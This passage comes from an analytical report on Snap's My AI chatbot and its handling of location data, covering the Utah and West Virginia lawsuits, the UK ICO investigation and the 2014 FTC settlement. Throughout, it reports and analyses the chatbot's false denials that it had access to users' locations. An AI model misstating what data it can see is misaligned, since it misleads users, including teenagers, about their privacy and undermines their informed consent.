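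The *Model Spec* did not exist in April 2023, so Snap cannot have broken it, and the wording above dates from October 2025. According to the OpenAI release notes, the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", a heading that would cover a chatbot's statements about which data it can see. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related promise never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise its models' objectivity, but this applies only to OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. It would not have covered My AI, because Snap wrote that chatbot's instructions.

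A written rule also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduce a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the *Model Spec*, and describe the document as a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. A good score on such tests would be encouraging for a company building a chatbot now, but it would do little to explain why an earlier model, under Snap's instructions, falsely denied having a user's location.

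## What users had agreed to and been told

Snap's defence was that users had already agreed to share their location. That could mean three things. Permission is the phone setting that gives the app access. Notice is what Snap tells users about how it will use their data. Informed consent means agreeing to a particular use while understanding it. Someone who tapped "Allow" in 2019 to see friends on Snap Map had given Snapchat permission that still applied in April 2023, but they could not have had My AI in mind because it didn't exist in 2019.

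The false denial also affected notice and consent, because one way people find out what an app does is by asking it. If a user had forgotten their location setting and believed My AI when it said it didn't have their location, they had no reason to change the setting.

### Snap's explanation of 26 April

A week after the general release, Snap wrote that "My AI does not collect any new location information". The account of the UK regulator, the ICO, supports this for data collected from the phone, since Snap derived the city from a position that the app already had permission to read. But Snap used the city for a new purpose and sent it to a new recipient, OpenAI. It may also have created new records, even if it derived them from data it could already access. According to the ICO, the data Snap collected for My AI by November 2023 included a timestamp, an IP address, a region and a city for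 users' messages. Snap kept this metadata for 180 days unless the user deleted their account first, so someone who chatted with My AI every day could leave a six-month record of the cities they had been in.

Snap also wrote that My AI had access to location only if users had already given Snapchat permission. The app's permission prompts support this, and there is no good evidence that Snap bypassed a user's refusal. But the permission covered the whole app. Snap listed Lenses, search and ads among the other uses of location, and its later help page tells users that location shared with Snapchat is also shared with My AI. Users who wanted the map had no separate setting to stop My AI from knowing their city. In the UK, Snap cited consent, contract and legitimate interests as legal grounds for My AI's use of data. The ICO did not assess whether Snap was entitled to rely on them.

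My AI's denial that it had access to users' locations was false for exactly those users who had given permission. Their permission is Snap's best argument that it was allowed to use their location, but it is also the best evidence that the chatbot's statement was wrong.

Snap wrote that My AI suggested places "in response to your requests" and could take the suggestions from Snap Map. Its example was a user asking for good Italian restaurants nearby. According to the ICO, Snap sent the user's city with every query, so a question about algebra homework would have included it too. A reader of Snap's description could easily conclude that My AI used location only when someone asked about places.

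Snap's fourth claim was that first-time users of My AI received a notice that the chatbot might use "information they share with Snapchat" to personalize its responses. Snap's description of the notice does not mention location, so users may have had to work out for themselves that "information" included it. Between May and December 2023, Snap's warning against sharing confidential or sensitive information with My AI appeared on a support page instead of in the notice. A revised notice reached iPhones on 18 December and Android phones on 22 December.

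The Utah Division of Consumer Protection alleges that the notice never required users to agree to anything. Its investigators found they could restart the app and use My AI without pressing "okay". They ran that test in 2025, so it is weak evidence about April 2023. If the notice worked the same way then, users could have opened My AI without reading the notice or agreeing to it.

Finally, Snap said there was a delay between users turning off location sharing and My AI no longer using their location, but did not say how long it was. A delay of a few minutes would hardly matter, but a delay of a few days would mean that My AI kept using location after the user had refused it. Before Snap's update, users could not reliably check by asking My AI, because it might deny having access to their location before, during and after the delay.

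### Ghost Mode

Ghost Mode is the hardest case for Snap because users who turn it on have deliberately chosen to hide their location. Snap states on its help page that My AI receives shared location "even in Ghost Mode", so the facts about the data are hardly in dispute. The disagreement is about what users would reasonably believe after turning the setting on.

Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025. In *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025), the Utah Department of Commerce called the case the first of its kind under the state's Consumer Privacy Act. Most of the complaint concerns addictive design, drug sales and sexual exploitation, but four paragraphs make allegations about location and My AI that no court has yet tested.

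The Utah Division of Consumer Protection says Snapchat tells users who turn on Ghost Mode that "your friends can't see your location". Utah argues that these users would reasonably assume all tracking had stopped, especially because Snap presents My AI as a friend. It describes the help page that explains otherwise as an "unlinked webpage". It also objects to Snap telling parents that location sharing is "Off by Default" and that teenagers have no option to share their location with people who aren't their friends.

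The argument about friendship has some force, because My AI had a name and an avatar and sat at the top of a user's friends list. Someone who hid their location from everyone on that list could easily think they had hidden it from My AI too. But the message on the Ghost Mode screen is accurate about human friends and contains no promise about Snapchat itself. Snap could have removed the doubt by adding "Snapchat and My AI still can".

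Utah's claim that My AI collects location under the "default settings" is weaker, because the app has to ask for location permission and Snap describes precise location sharing as off by default. The two accounts are compatible if Utah means that My AI receives the location by default once a user has granted permission. Parents could still be confused, because "location sharing" can mean sharing with friends or with Snap.

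The four paragraphs contain no survey of what users think Ghost Mode does. A simple test would be to show 1,000 Snapchat users the screen and ask who can still see their location. If 700 said "nobody", Utah's reading would look reasonable, but if only 50 did, that would suggest most people understood the setting. The only evidence for now is anecdotal, such as the user in April 2023 who went to turn on Ghost Mode after My AI named their location.

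Snap sued in federal court 11 days before Utah filed its own suit. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argued that Utah's threatened case would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also invoked Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from many claims over what other people post. Snap listed its safeguards for teenagers, including location sharing that is off by default and a control that lets parents block My AI from responding to their child. The list does not mention Ghost Mode. East Idaho News reported in *Utah sues Snapchat, claiming its features keep kids addicted* that, after Utah sued, Snap accused the state of trying to circumvent an earlier court ruling. None of this explains why users should have known that My AI could still receive their location.

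In July 2025 much of the complaint's blacked-out text became public. Utah's announcement, which Utah Policy published as *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*, called the launch of My AI "reckless". The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) included the Ghost Mode claim in its report on the release. But the argument and the help-page quotation had been public since June, so the release barely changed the dispute about location.

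West Virginia made a similar allegation on 5 November 2026, when its attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Snap in Kanawha County Circuit Court under consumer protection law. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state alleges that turning on Ghost Mode does not stop My AI from getting a child's location. It also alleges that Snap told users in its privacy policy that it did not share private communications with service providers, although it sent their conversations with My AI to OpenAI. The attorney general's announcement did not include a response from Snap.

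Neither case has produced a ruling on Ghost Mode. On 24 March 2026 a federal judge, Jill Parrish, dismissed Snap's suit against Utah. Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026) reported that she did so to avoid interfering with the state-court case. MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026) reported that she also found Utah had not sued in bad faith. Utah can therefore pursue its allegations in state court, where it still has to prove them. West Virginia's case is only a month old.

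### The UK investigation

The ICO met with Snap on 20 April 2023, the day after @rewolfe27 posted the screenshots. Snap had asked for the meeting in March. The regulator later investigated whether Snap had properly assessed My AI's risks before launching it, a separate question from whether the chatbot told users the truth.

In a notice issued on 6 October 2023, the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap's first four impact assessments were inadequate. It proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the company had produced a better one. One criticism was that Snap had failed to consider what people expected to happen to their geolocation data. Another was that users, particularly those aged 13 to 17, might not understand how a new kind of technology used their information.

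In a fifth assessment, submitted on 22 November, Snap acknowledged that even knowing a user's city could put their privacy, and possibly their physical safety, at risk if combined with what they had told My AI. For example, the names of a teenager's school and sports team might be enough to identify them once their city is known. Snap also rated the risk that teenagers would misunderstand My AI's use of their data as high before safeguards and low after them.

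The ICO accepted this assessment in its decision of 21 May 2024. On geolocation, it was satisfied that Snap had considered public concerns and had mentioned personalization in the first-use notice. This only weakly answers the original criticism, because a user can know that a chatbot personalizes its answers without realizing that it has their city. But the ICO was judging whether Snap had assessed the risk, and it explicitly declined to endorse several of Snap's conclusions about what users expect.

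The ICO cleared only the fifth assessment, which it found met the legal standard as of 22 November 2023, seven months after the general release. It did not find that the earlier assessments had met the standard, and it described their treatment of risk as "cursory".

The ICO cleared Snap of failing to consult it before launch. The law requires that consultation when a high risk remains after safeguards, and all four early assessments had recorded such a risk for users aged 13 to 17. Snap said this was a mistake and that it had judged the risk to be medium. The ICO noted that such an important error had remained in four versions of the document, but it accepted the explanation, which a senior executive supported in a signed witness statement.

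The ICO made no findings about Snap's wider compliance with data protection law, and its decision does not mention the false denial. The closest reference is to a risk Snap itself had listed, that My AI might give "misleading responses". The ICO observed that people can lose control over their data when a company gives them too little information. It did not extend this reasoning to false information, though it applies at least as strongly there.

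### The 2014 settlement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had accused Snapchat of falsely denying access to location once before, in 2014. According to the FTC, the company told users in its privacy policy that the app did not track or access their location, but the Android app sent location information to an outside analytics company from October 2012 to February 2013.

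Android had notified users that the app might access their location, but the FTC still treated the contrary statement in the privacy policy as deceptive. This is the closest precedent for judging Snap's defence in 2023, since it suggests that a correct notice from the phone does not excuse a false statement by the company.

Snapchat settled without admitting the allegations. The order forbids it to misrepresent how it protects the privacy of users' information, including what information it collects. It also requires a privacy programme, with independent assessments every two years. The order lasts for 20 years, until December 2034, so it was in force when My AI gave its denials. Snapchat paid no fine under the settlement, but it can face financial penalties if it breaks the order.

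Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC applies the test from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. The test does not require intent, so it does not depend on whether My AI could lie or whether anyone at Snap meant to mislead users.

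### Whether a chatbot's answer counts as the company's

The false statement in 2014 was in Snapchat's own privacy policy, while the one in 2023 came from a language model, and there is no evidence that anyone at Snap had approved it. Whether the FTC's test covers such an answer is an open question. The analysis below does not rest on a ruling about My AI.

Snap is arguably responsible because My AI was its product, carried its brand and was answering a question about Snap's data practices. If a recorded message on Snap's phone line had said the same thing, few people would doubt that the statement was Snap's. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection treats My AI's "I'm safe to use" as Snap's own statement. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about fares from its website chatbot. That decision does not bind US courts, and the customer had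 lost money by relying on the chatbot's answer.

Snap's warning about the chatbot's mistakes is a weaker defense here than it would be if My AI had been wrong about something users could look up elsewhere, such as the height of a mountain, because only Snap knew what it was sending to OpenAI. Snap could also argue that a reasonable person would check the privacy policy, but the denial was plausible, specific and in the first person, so even a careful user might not have thought it needed checking.

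Section 230 seems a poor defence because the denial came from My AI, not from another user. Materiality might be harder to establish. A user has a good case that the denial mattered only if they would have turned off the location permission after a truthful answer. On balance, the denial looks like the kind of statement the test should cover, although a regulator would still need evidence of how many users received it and what they would have done if told the truth.

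On 16 January 2025 the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department, after an investigation that began as a check on Snap's compliance with the 2014 order. The agency did not publish the complaint. It said the complaint concerned alleged risks and harms to young users, and there is no sign that it was about location. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman four days later, objected to the referral. No public lawsuit appears to have followed.
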